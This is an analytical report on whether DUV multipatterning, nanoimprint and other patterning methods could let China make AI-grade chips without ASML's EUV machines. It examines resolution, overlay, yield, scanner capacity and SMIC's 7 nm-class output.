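# Could alternatives to EUV lithography weaken export controls on AI chips?

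## What is the EUV chokepoint, and what would count as eroding it?

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Chipmakers use it for the finest layers of advanced processors, including those that train and run AI models. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines, and since 2019 the Dutch government, at the urging of the United States, has refused to let it ship them to China. This refusal is one of the main limits on how many AI chips China can make.

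Alternative patterning means forming such patterns without light from an ASML machine. Engineers can press the patterns into a soft film with a mould (nanoimprint), draw them with electron beams, let certain polymers separate to form them (self-assembly), or try a different light source. Whether any of these methods could give a sanctioned state its own supply of AI chips depends partly on physics, more on manufacturing, and a good deal on what counts as success.

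### How a chip layer is made

A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a silicon wafer 300 mm across. To make one layer, the chipmaker coats the wafer with resist, a light-sensitive film. A scanner then projects a shrunken image of the layer's pattern from a mask onto a small area of the resist. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes how the machine shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy, repeating this until copies cover the wafer. A developer fluid washes away the exposed resist (or, with some resists, the unexposed part). Etching removes material wherever no resist protects it. The chipmaker strips off the remaining resist, fills the gaps with metal or insulator, polishes the surface flat and starts on the next layer.

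Making a modern 7 nm logic chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The lowest layers form the transistors, and the upper layers form the wiring that connects them. If a vertical connection misses its wire, the circuit stays open or shorts to a neighbour. The error in placing one layer's pattern over the layer below is called overlay, and the tightest layers tolerate only a few nanometres of it. So a tool that prints perfect 10 nm lines still cannot make a processor if it places them 15 nm off.

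### How small a scanner can print

Engineers measure density by pitch, the distance from one repeated feature to the next, or by half of it, the half-pitch. For a projected image the smallest half-pitch follows from a formula that ASML gives as the Rayleigh criterion:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the resist, the mask design and the angle of the illumination. Engineers can lower k1 with effort, but never below 0.25, because an image needs at least two beams of light to enter the lens. Dense lines on the mask split light into separate beams, and the finer the pitch, the wider the angles between them. The smallest half-pitch at which two beams still fit in the lens is 0.25 × wavelength / NA.

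The table shows the formula's results for EUV and for the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography, which sends 193 nm light through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer.

| | Wavelength | NA | k1 | Half-pitch | Limit at k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.28 | about 40 nm | about 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.32 | about 13 nm | about 10 nm |

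EUV light has a wavelength fourteen times shorter, but the half-pitch shrinks only about threefold because EUV machines collect a much narrower cone of light. Almost every material absorbs light at 13.5 nm, so these machines have to focus with mirrors instead of lenses, and the mirrors cannot collect as wide a cone. The formula also explains much of the appeal of the alternatives. Imprint, electron beams and self-assembly do not use lenses or mirrors to project the image of a mask, so this particular limit does not apply to them.

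None of these half-pitches matches the names chipmakers give their processes. "7 nm" and "5 nm" are labels for successive generations, or nodes, and no feature on a 5 nm chip has to measure 5 nm. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, makes most of the world's advanced chips. Its tightest metal lines have a pitch of about 40 nm on its 7 nm process and somewhat under 30 nm on its 5 nm process, which is close to the smallest pitch EUV can print in one exposure. Companies choose their own labels, so a claim to have made "5 nm" chips without EUV means little until someone measures the pitch and transistor density.

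A single DUV immersion exposure can print lines at a pitch of about 80 nm, twice the pitch that the 7 nm generation needs. Multipatterning builds one dense layer from several coarser patterns. The chipmaker can split the layer between two or more masks and expose and etch each in turn, so that the second set of lines falls between the first. Or it can print coarse lines once, coat their sides with a thin film, and remove the original lines, which leaves two lines of film (spacers) for every line printed. Repeating the process gives four. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the dozen or so most critical layers of a 7 nm chip need such doubling or quadrupling, and that a Chinese fab (a chip factory) therefore uses one and a half to two times as many immersion-scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. The added exposures and steps also create more chances for misalignment and defects.

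### Throughput and yield

Throughput is the number of wafers a tool can process in an hour. The ASML immersion scanners that Chinese firms have mostly bought process 275 to 330 wafers an hour, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. At the lower rate, a machine that never stopped would make about 2.4 million passes a year. A pass is one exposure of one wafer, so a layer that takes four passes uses four times as much capacity as a layer that takes one.

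Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work, a die being the rectangle of silicon that becomes one chip. The simplest model assumes that fatal defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre. A die of area A then collects D × A defects on average, and the chance that it has none is

Y = exp(−D × A)

Under this rule, defects reduce yield much more for large AI processors than for small chips. A 6 cm² die has a yield of exp(−0.6), or about 55%, at 0.1 defects per cm², but only exp(−6), or about 0.25%, at 1 defect per cm². A 300 mm wafer holds roughly 90 dies of that size, so the cleaner process produces about 50 good processors per wafer, while the dirtier one produces one every four or five wafers. A 1 cm² phone chip would still have a yield of 37% on the dirtier process. A domestically made phone processor is therefore weak evidence that the same factory could supply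 AI data centres.

The model underestimates the yields of large chips, because real defects cluster and designers include spare circuits or switch off broken ones. But it still shows how demanding the target is. D includes defects from every layer, and 0.1 per cm² comes to about 70 fatal defects on a whole wafer. With 80 lithography steps, that allows less than one fatal defect per wafer for each step, including the etching and deposition that go with it.

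### The chokepoint

ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, which make their light by vaporizing 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser. Fedasiuk and Torres write that each machine costs $150 million to $400 million and has over 100,000 parts. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* says the company spent €4.7 billion on research and development that year and bought from 5,100 suppliers, though these figures cover all its products. ASML also dominates immersion DUV. Fedasiuk and Torres put its share of shipments at 90%, while AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses a figure of 98.7% for 2024, with Nikon of Japan holding the rest.

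China came close to getting an EUV machine in 2018, when the Dutch authorities licensed ASML to sell one to a Chinese customer, according to Evertiq's *Dutch cancel ASML chip-equipment sale to China*. The Trump administration then tried to stop the sale. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government, and White House officials shared a classified intelligence report with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. Around the time of Rutte's visit to Washington in July 2019, the Dutch government declined to renew the licence. According to van Gerven's *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure*, the United States had no formal power to forbid the sale, though it could appeal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which member states coordinate their controls on goods with military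 uses. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has bought one EUV machine, which is still in the Netherlands.

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had raised concerns with ASML that an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML replied that it had never shipped one there, nor any component specially designed for one, according to *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* by Shah, Dey and Peverieri. An internal ASML presentation lists 314 EUV systems in operation and 26 retired, none in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. US officials told Bloomberg they had information that ASML had exported equipment associated with EUV, such as gear for transporting the machines, but they declined to show it. Until they produce their evidence, ASML's account is more likely, since a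 scanner weighs 180 tonnes, stays in continuous contact with ASML and needs the company's help to move.

Denying China EUV matters for AI because total computing power is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each, and the lack of EUV lowers both. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018 and now makes 2 nm chips, while 7 nm is still the most advanced node at which China can produce in quantity. Each Chinese chip therefore holds fewer transistors and does less work per watt. Multipatterning also reduces the number of working chips that a given set of scanners can produce. Fedasiuk and Torres, who argue for tighter controls on DUV, put China's current output at 1–2% of the capacity of the US-led chip industry. They also name memory and packaging as bottlenecks, so lithography does not explain the whole gap.

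*The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that China could partly make up for having weaker chips by installing them in large numbers. This would take more electricity, which China is well placed to supply. The number of chips a country can produce therefore matters at least as much as how small it can print their features.

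### Four levels of erosion

Forecasts of when China will "have" EUV vary widely, partly because they concern different milestones. CNAS says a Chinese prototype might be commercially viable in 2030 at the earliest. The specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable machine within ten years. AI Futures Project criticizes a Metaculus forecasting question that depends on the phrase "fully functional EUV lithography machine", since a single prototype might meet that description many years before volume production. ASML itself had what could be called pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006 to 2019.

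The same ambiguity affects every form of alternative patterning, so it helps to separate four levels of success:

1. **Working demonstration.** A tool or process prints fine patterns, or makes a few working chips, under controlled conditions.
2. **Small strategic production.** A factory makes thousands or tens of thousands of advanced AI dies a year, for users such as armed forces or intelligence services that will pay almost any price.
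3. **Volume at high cost.** A state gets AI-grade logic: large processor dies of roughly the 7 nm class or better, in the hundreds of thousands or millions that data centres need. Each die costs well above the foreign equivalent, and the state covers the difference.
4. **Competitive parity.** The method comes close enough to EUV in cost, yield and performance that a chipmaker free to buy from ASML might choose it anyway.

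The boundaries are matters of judgement, and the one between strategic production and volume production is the vaguest. For a sense of scale, Huawei's reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies.

China's EUV programme has not clearly passed even the demonstration level. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype that could generate some EUV light. The prototype had still made no chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). In October a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype light source and promised to commercialize it within three to five years, though its reported performance is far below what production requires. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told Jo that Esol, a South Korean maker of inspection equipment, could just as truthfully announce that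 it had developed an EUV source and printed a pattern. Ahn thinks this would have "little significance for commercial chip production". Printing a pattern does not test overlay across 80 steps, defect density or wafers per hour.

Strategic production can tolerate very low yields, but only up to a point. At 1 defect per cm², making 10,000 working dies of 6 cm² each would take about 45,000 wafers. At a yield of 20%, it would take fewer than 600. A determined state could process 600 wafers with a handful of slow tools, so a method that no commercial firm would use may still matter to a military planner, although production on that scale would barely change the balance of AI computing power.

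The controls would lose much of their force if a sanctioned state could make chips in volume, even at high cost, but money alone is not enough to achieve this. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process, which relies on DUV multipatterning, costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent and yields as little as 20%. A subsidy can cover the cost of scrapped wafers, but it cannot recover the machine time used to make them. A factory with a 20% yield needs four times as many tools as one with an 80% yield to produce the same number of working chips, and a sanctioned state is already short of tools.

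A sanctioned state needs much less than competitive parity with EUV, because its chipmakers cannot buy EUV machines at any price. Parity matters more in the world market, where a country whose method matched EUV could sell chips and tools. Withholding ASML's machines would also give the Netherlands and the United States little leverage over that country.

China already makes 7 nm-class chips with DUV multipatterning, so a new method weakens the chokepoint only to the extent that it adds finer pitch, more good dies, lower cost, or less dependence on scanners that ASML built and services. At a press round table in September 2026, Richard Yu, who chairs Huawei's device business, called EUV key to making advanced chips and acknowledged that China still relies on DUV (IT之家, *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发*, 2026). Each route is tested below against the four levels, with DUV multipatterning as the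 benchmark.

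## How far can a sanctioned chipmaker get with older DUV scanners?

SMIC makes a phone processor whose finest wires are 32.5 nm apart, centre to centre. The ASML scanners it uses cannot, on their own, print lines closer together than about 72 nm, so SMIC uses spacers to achieve the tighter spacing. Any alternative to EUV has to beat what SMIC can already do with these scanners and spacers.

### From 80 nm to 20 nm

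Suppose a chipmaker needs lines at a 20 nm pitch and has a scanner that prints them at 80 nm. The spacer method works like this:

1. Print lines at an 80 nm pitch and etch them down to a width of 30 nm. Engineers call these temporary lines mandrels.
2. Deposit a film 10 nm thick over everything. It covers the top and both sides of each mandrel, and the floor between them.
3. Etch straight down until the film has gone from the tops and the floor. It remains on the sides.
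4. Remove the mandrels. Each leaves behind two lines of film, 10 nm wide, and the pitch is now 40 nm.
5. Treat these lines as new mandrels and repeat steps 2 to 4. The pitch is now 20 nm.

The process is called self-aligned double patterning (SADP) if it stops after step 4, and self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) if it continues through step 5. SADP can reduce the scanner's minimum pitch from 72 nm to 36 nm, and SAQP can reduce it to 18 nm. Since 18 nm is finer than the wire pitch of TSMC's 5 nm process, resolution is not the limit on DUV.

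The second halving needs no extra exposure, because the thickness of the film determines where the new lines go. But it needs another deposition and more etching and cleaning, and each of these steps can leave defects.

Spacers also produce only regular parallel lines, which join at the ends because the film runs all the way round each mandrel. A circuit needs wires that start and stop in particular places, so the chipmaker has to cut the lines with further exposures. Each cut must sever one line and miss its neighbours. At a fine pitch the cuts often lie too close together for one DUV exposure, so engineers divide them among several masks. (Other tools might make these cuts, a possibility taken up later.)

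Errors build up with each step. Edge-placement error, the distance between where a feature's edge should be and where it is, combines overlay error with errors in width. In the example above, the first film's thickness sets the width of half the gaps between the final lines, the mandrel's width sets a quarter, and the remaining quarter are whatever space is left over. If the mandrels come out 32 nm wide instead of 30, a quarter of the gaps grow from 10 nm to 12 and another quarter shrink to 8.

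The cuts then have to line up with this uneven grid. The edge of a cut should fall in the middle of a gap. With equal lines and gaps, that leaves a margin of 5 nm on either side at a 20 nm pitch, compared with 10 nm at a 40 nm pitch. ASML's current flagship immersion scanners have an overlay of 2.5 nm, according to James. That alone uses up half of the 5 nm margin.

### What SMIC has made

SMIC has sold 7 nm-class chips since 2022. Its third version of the process, N+3, appears in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. Engineers at the research firm SemiAnalysis cut one open and compared it with a phone chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process for which TSMC can use EUV. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, report these pitches:

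| Layer | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 | SMIC's likely method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | 30–32 nm | 34 nm | SAQP, from lines printed at 128 nm |
| Lowest wires (M0) | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm | SAQP |
| Second level (M1) | 38 nm | 57 nm | SADP |
| Third level (M2) | 40 nm | about 40 nm | SADP |

SMIC's N+3 process has 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than N6 at 108 million. SMIC reaches this density with tighter wires and space-saving layouts, such as placing electrical contacts directly over the working part of the transistor. N6 has nearly the same density without quadruple patterning in its wires. The wire pitch in SMIC's M1 and M2 layers is already close to 36 nm, the minimum for double patterning, so another shrink would probably require quadruple patterning in those layers as well.

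TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* describes N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm process, well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, although some observers had thought the Kirin 9030 might be a 5 nm chip. This makes the published yield figures for SMIC's "5 nm" process hard to interpret. The American Enterprise Institute cites 20%, and a press report reposted on SemiWiki gives about 30%. Both figures come from reports published before any outsiders had examined the process, so they are closer to forecasts than measurements. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, quoted by 3DTested, expects "significant yield challenges" on N+3 because of its tight metal pitch.

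Huawei's chip designs provide better evidence of SMIC's yields. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Huawei's main AI processor of 2025 used two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, many of them made by TSMC. Its successor, the Ascend 950, relies much more on SMIC and uses two dies of about 400 mm². Epoch thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies because more of them would work. For illustration, it supposes that 70% of SMIC's phone processors work. In the simple yield model, that means about 0.26 defects per cm², so 18% of 665 mm² dies would work, compared with 35% of 400 mm² dies.

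Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis put it at 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But Nikkei's sources, cited in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), put China's total output below 20,000 wafers in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. The figures may differ partly because the first is for installed capacity and the second is for actual output.

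SMIC is also no longer the only producer. Ahmad and Wagner write that the government directed SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. Hua Hong should reach several thousand 7 nm-class wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

### How many dies could the scanners print?

Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) estimated capacity by counting scanners. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024. If Chinese buyers took 70% of them, they got about 90. At 2.4 million passes a year each, those machines could make about 216 million, which Fedasiuk and Torres estimate is enough for "several million" 7 nm-class wafers. They conclude that China's whole fleet of several hundred machines can almost certainly print the 1.6 million logic dies that Huawei wants in 2026.

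The number of machines is fairly well supported. Tom's Hardware also reports 129 shipments in 2024, and the House Select Committee on the CCP found that China is buying these scanners aggressively. The 70% share comes from CNAS, so the two think tanks are not independent sources for it. The other inputs are more generous, because the 90 machines went to the whole Chinese industry, including makers of memory and older kinds of chip, and the figure of 2.4 million passes allows for no downtime.

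Suppose, more pessimistically, that only 30 of the 90 machines make advanced logic, that they run at half their theoretical rate, and that each wafer needs 100 immersion passes. The last figure is high, since older scanners can print many of the coarser layers. The 30 machines would then process 360,000 wafers a year, or 30,000 a month. A wafer holds about 80 dies of 665 mm². At a yield of 20%, Huawei's 1.6 million dies would take 100,000 wafers, less than a third of the total. One year's scanner purchases would fall short of the target only if the yield were below about 6%.

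At least for scanners, AEI's conclusion therefore holds even if its inputs are far too optimistic. Other things limit production first. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI processors in 2026, each with two logic dies, and finds that the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei more than the supply of logic does. Other Chinese firms seem to be worse off. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited output as a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than chip design. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and that the company was raising prices.

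A new method that only increased the supply of 7 nm wafers would help the firms waiting for capacity at SMIC, but it would do little for Huawei until memory supply improves. A method would be more useful if it produced denser chips or ended China's dependence on ASML.

### China's own immersion scanners

China is also trying to end its dependence on ASML by building its own DUV scanners. In July 2026 The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). Aishengna has absorbed teams from China's two main scanner developers: Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, and Yuliangsheng, a newer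 firm with links to Huawei. The planned customers are SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna has delivered the first five machines.

Customers will use the first machines for testing, so "production" overstates how far along the scanner is. It reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with multipatterning. But nobody has published its throughput or overlay, and James notes that no one has shown a machine in public. The Financial Times compared an earlier Yuliangsheng prototype to a model that ASML introduced in 2008. Many critical components still come from Japan, and late deliveries of parts have held output to about five machines this year.

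Five or even 25 machines is far fewer than the 131 that ASML shipped in 2025, but the gap matters less for AI chips because printing them takes few scanners. On the harsh assumptions above, fewer than ten ASML scanners could print Huawei's 1.6 million dies. Twenty-five Chinese machines could print as many even if each ran at less than half the speed, provided their overlay was good enough and they kept running, but there is no evidence on either point.

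Forecasts of when China will have a capable machine differ partly because they assume different levels of capability. UBS analysts expect Chinese immersion scanners to reach high-volume manufacturing in two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. AI Futures Project expects Chinese scanners good enough to make 7 nm chips to be in large-scale use in the mid-2030s. One of its methods equates the Chinese prototype of 2025 with ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took eight more years to ship a scanner capable of 7 nm, and TSMC began volume production at that node three years later. At the same pace, China would reach this stage in 2033–2036.

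The two forecasts are compatible if China first makes scanners for 28 nm chips and then needs most of another decade to improve them. However, AI Futures Project bases its dates on the history of one company, ASML, which had no finished machine to copy, while China has several hundred.

### Parts and service

Until domestic scanners are good enough, China's advanced chips depend on machines that ASML still maintains. A scanner must stay aligned to within a few nanometres while its stages accelerate back and forth all day, and its lasers and optics age. CNAS cites an expert who says the machines need ASML maintenance about every six months, and it argues that withdrawing this service would significantly degrade China's fleet within a year. The MATCH Act, a US bill, would ban such servicing at China's leading chipmakers.

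The one-year figure is uncertain. CNAS, which supports a ban, attributes it only to an unnamed expert. Chinese fabs have also been preparing for a cut-off, according to James, by using third-party engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running. Advanced production would probably suffer first, because a scanner whose overlay has drifted by a few nanometres can still make 28 nm chips but may ruin a layer that needs SAQP and several cuts. However, fabs could move their best machines and scarce spare parts to advanced production.

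By contrast, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, argues in *Lithography War* for continuing to service the ASML immersion scanners in China, estimated at 350. Ending service, the engineer argues, would let Aishengna repair the machines, take them apart and learn from them. Aishengna would benefit most from the data the scanners generate about their own performance, which ASML uses to improve its designs and which even the fabs cannot see. The engineer also argues that continued supply keeps ASML's Chinese rivals weak, because no fab will struggle with an inferior domestic scanner while it can buy from ASML.

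AI Futures Project supports this last point. It found that Chinese chipmakers have shown little interest in domestic scanners, and calls ASML's machines overwhelmingly the better economic choice wherever they are available. The claim about reverse engineering is harder to assess, since China can already dismantle scanners that it owns. But while ASML keeps a machine running, a fab has little reason to give it up or give an ASML competitor access to it. Both camps agree that China cannot yet maintain the fleet to ASML's standard, but they disagree about how fast it would learn if it had to.

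### The remaining gap

Huawei is expected to produce about a million Ascend 950s in 2026, and these depend mainly on SMIC. By the levels set out earlier, DUV multipatterning has therefore already brought China to volume production at high cost, but the resulting chips have not kept up with those made using EUV.

TSMC's N3P, the 3 nm process that Nvidia uses for its latest processors, holds about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, twice as many as N+3. The gap in power efficiency is harder to measure because it also depends on chip design. Ahmad and Wagner found that Apple's low-power phone core does 20% more work at 1 W than Huawei's fastest core does at 4.5 W, and they attribute the difference to both the process and the design.

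The cost of each working die depends heavily on yield. If a SMIC wafer costs 45% more than TSMC's equivalent, and only 20% of its dies work compared with 80% of TSMC's, each working die costs SMIC nearly six times as much.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI processors in 2026 and Huawei to make 1.5 million. Nvidia's are also far more powerful, so Huawei's would provide less than 4% as much total computing power. Much of that shortfall is due to memory.

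SMIC still has room to improve. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its next process, N+4, could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the density of TSMC's 5 nm process. A later one, N+5, could reach 164 million by moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer. Each step would be harder and more expensive than the last. TSMC already makes 2 nm chips and plans to produce 1.6 nm-class chips by 2028, so Epoch expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking one layer of logic on another, but its first AI processor built this way is not due until 2030, two years after Nvidia's first.

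## Can nanoimprint produce AI-grade logic?

SMIC needs a scanner exposure, two rounds of spacers and several cuts to make its densest wires. Nanoimprint could form the same layer in one step, because a mould can hold lines, line ends and holes in almost any arrangement. The most advanced imprint machine is the FPA-1200NZ2C, which the Japanese firm Canon put on sale in October 2023. Grant Willson introduced its process in 1999. Molecular Imprints, a spin-out from the University of Texas at Austin, developed the process further, and Canon bought the company's semiconductor business in 2014.

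### One imprint, step by step

The mould, or template, is a plate of fused silica about 15 cm square. The pattern covers 26 × 33 mm at its centre, the same area (or field) that a scanner exposes at a time. It takes about 100 fields to cover a wafer. Sreenivasan (2017), in *Nanoimprint lithography steppers for volume fabrication of leading-edge semiconductor integrated circuits*, describes what the machine does at each one:

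1. An inkjet head lays down 10,000 to 100,000 tiny drops of liquid resist. Software places more liquid where the template has more hollows to fill.
2. Pressure bows the template outward by 10–15 micrometres, so that its centre touches the drops first. The template then flattens, merging the drops into a film and leaving little trapped gas.
3. Capillary action draws the resist into the grooves of the template. Any very small bubbles dissolve in the liquid.
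4. While the resist is still liquid, microscopes look through the template at gratings on the template and the wafer. The overlapping gratings form a moiré pattern that reveals offsets of less than 1 nm. Sixteen actuators squeeze the template's edges to fit the field below, and a laser heats selected spots on the wafer to correct more complicated distortions.
5. Ultraviolet light hardens the resist.
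6. The machine lifts the template off in about a tenth of a second. A release coating makes the resist cling about 25 times more weakly to the template than to the wafer.

The whole cycle takes about 1.5 seconds, mostly for filling and alignment. Some resist remains beneath the pattern, in a layer 13–25 nm thick for a typical 20 nm feature. The chipmaker etches this layer away and then continues as it would after EUV.

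### Why the template sets the resolution

The ultraviolet light only hardens resist that already has its final shape, so its wavelength does not limit the width of the lines. The limit is how fine a line can be carved into the template. Sreenivasan cites experiments that replicated features smaller than 3 nm. On its product page for the *FPA-1200NZ2C*, Canon gives a minimum linewidth of 14 nm and predicts 10 nm with better templates. If the gaps are as wide as the lines, these linewidths give pitches of 28 nm and 20 nm, compared with 32.5 nm for SMIC's tightest wires.

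A template is harder to produce than a scanner's mask because its pattern has to be the same size as the printed one. A mask's pattern is four times larger, and the scanner's lens shrinks any errors along with it, whereas errors in a template print at full size. In *Nanoimprint Lithography*, a SemiAnalysis critique, Koch and Patel (2025) estimate that the critical layers of advanced chips need template features of about 20 nm, half the size of the smallest features on today's most advanced masks. Sreenivasan, who worked for Canon's imprint subsidiary when he wrote his paper, thinks the disadvantage is smaller than this comparison suggests, because masks now also carry tiny correction features and have 16 times the area to write.

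Dai Nippon Printing (DNP), which makes Canon's templates, announced one with 10 nm lines in December 2025. SpaceDaily reports that DNP made it with self-aligned double patterning, so imprint still requires spacers at the finest pitches. But the template maker uses them once, on a master, while SMIC has to use them on every wafer.

Writing a master with an electron beam takes at least eight hours, according to Koch and Patel, so DNP uses imprint to make cheap copies for production. *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography* (Resnick, 2026), a set of slides from Canon's subsidiary, reports that feature positions on three copies of one master matched to within about 0.4 nm.

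### Overlay

Published figures for Canon's overlay range from 4 nm down to 1.8 nm, largely because some measure single-machine overlay and others measure mix-and-match overlay. Single-machine overlay compares two layers that the same tool imprinted, so many of the tool's distortions recur in both layers and cancel out. Mix-and-match overlay compares an imprinted layer with one from another machine, usually an immersion scanner, which distorts the pattern differently.

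Canon's engineers have published both kinds of figure, including in *High volume semiconductor manufacturing using nanoimprint lithography* (Hamaya, Seki and colleagues, 2018) and *Nanoimprint lithography methods for achieving sub-3nm overlay* (Yamamoto, Wada and colleagues, 2021). The lowest figure comes from a Chinese commentary, *绕开DUV的中国答卷* (虎嗅网, 2026). Where the table gives two numbers, they are for the two directions across the wafer.

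| Overlay | Type | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm or better | Specification, type not stated | Current | Canon |
| 3.4 nm | Mix-and-match | 2018 | Hamaya and colleagues |
| 2.5 nm | Single-machine | 2018 | Yamamoto and colleagues |
| 2.1 / 1.9 nm | Single-machine | 2018 | Hamaya and colleagues |
| 2.4 / 2.2 nm | Mix-and-match, average | Presented in 2026 | Resnick |
| 1.8 nm | Single-machine | Reported in 2026 | 虎嗅网 |

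The 4 nm figure is presumably what Canon promises customers, while the others are test results. For logic, the mix-and-match figures matter most, because a fab that imprinted its densest layers would still print the rest with scanners. Resnick's mix-and-match figures are the best, although a label on the plot suggests the data are from December 2021. Each figure is the average error plus three standard deviations, so the error at a few points can be much larger. On the best wafer, the largest single error was 6.3 nm.

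Whether Canon's average overlay error of 2.4 nm is small enough depends on the wire pitch. *Nanoimprint lithography performance advances for new application spaces* (Ifuku, Yonekawa et al., 2024) gives the overlay budget for critical DRAM layers as 15–20% of the half-pitch. By that rule, wires at SMIC's 32.5 nm pitch allow an error of 2.4–3.3 nm, which Canon's average just meets. Wires at a 20 nm pitch allow only 1.5–2 nm, which it misses. Imprint is attractive because it can print 10 nm lines, but it cannot yet place them accurately enough.

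Koch and Patel are harsher, and judge Canon's overlay error about four times too large. They think the problem is solvable, but perhaps only with major changes to the machine. Canon's tool measures alignment marks at the corners of each field as it imprints. ASML's scanners use a second stage to measure about ten times as many marks across the wafer while they expose another wafer. Canon can also reduce the error, according to Yamamoto and colleagues, by adjusting the resist drops so that the template bends less over an uneven wafer, and by building a template whose distortion offsets the one already on the wafer.

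### Defects and yield

Resnick reports five months of defect counts from a test template with dense lines at a half-pitch of 20-odd nanometres. The highest of 32 readings was 0.03 random defects per cm². Most defects came from hollows the resist had not filled and from collapsed features. *A review of nanoimprint lithography for high-volume semiconductor device manufacturing* (Resnick and Choi, 2017) reported about 5 defects per cm² across a batch of 25 wafers. The test conditions probably differed, but defect density still appears to have fallen more than a hundredfold.

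Canon considers the new defect level good enough for mass production of 3D NAND flash memory. But memory chips have spare cells to replace faulty ones, and most logic circuits don't. Sreenivasan writes that memory can tolerate about 1–10 defects per cm², and logic 100 to 1,000 times fewer. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanoimprint lithography presses into manufacturing markets*, which dates from Molecular Imprints' time, gives a target of less than 0.01 imprint defects per cm². Canon's worst reading is three times that limit.

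For a chip with n imprinted layers, each with D fatal defects per cm², the yield model from earlier becomes

Y = exp(−n × D × A)

For a 6 cm² die, this gives:

| Defects per cm² per layer | 1 imprinted layer | 5 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 74% | 22% | 0.25% |
| 0.03 (Canon's worst reading) | 84% | 41% | 2.7% |
| 0.005 | 97% | 86% | 55% |

Twenty layers is somewhat more than the dozen or so that need multipatterning at 7 nm. With twenty layers at Canon's worst measured defect density, two or three of the 90 dies on a wafer would be good. To reach a 55% yield, the defect density would have to fall to a sixth of that level.

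The model may overstate how many chips imprint defects would ruin, since not every defect ruins a chip and most of Canon's readings were below 0.03. But the table leaves out damage to the template, as well as defects from etching, deposition and all the layers that the fab prints with scanners.

### How long a template lasts

A defect in the template recurs at the same spot in every field it prints, whereas a random defect spoils one die. A field has room for only one 6 cm² die, so a single fatal defect within the die's area makes the template useless for that chip.

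A nanoimprint template comes within about 25 nm of the wafer in every field, so any hard particle thicker than the film of resist between them can permanently damage the template. A scanner's mask, by contrast, never touches the wafer, and a thin membrane called a pellicle keeps dust off it.

Canon has therefore worked to keep particles out of the machine, for instance by polishing parts and blowing a curtain of clean air around the template. Resnick says several imprint stations now meet the target of one added particle per 2,500 wafers. He says a template lasts 80 lots (2,000 wafers, at the normal 25 per lot), by which time it has gained 0.1 defects per cm². This lifetime is consistent with the particle rate. A density of 0.1 per cm² is a little under one defect per field, which a template would reach after about 2,100 wafers if every particle causes one defect.

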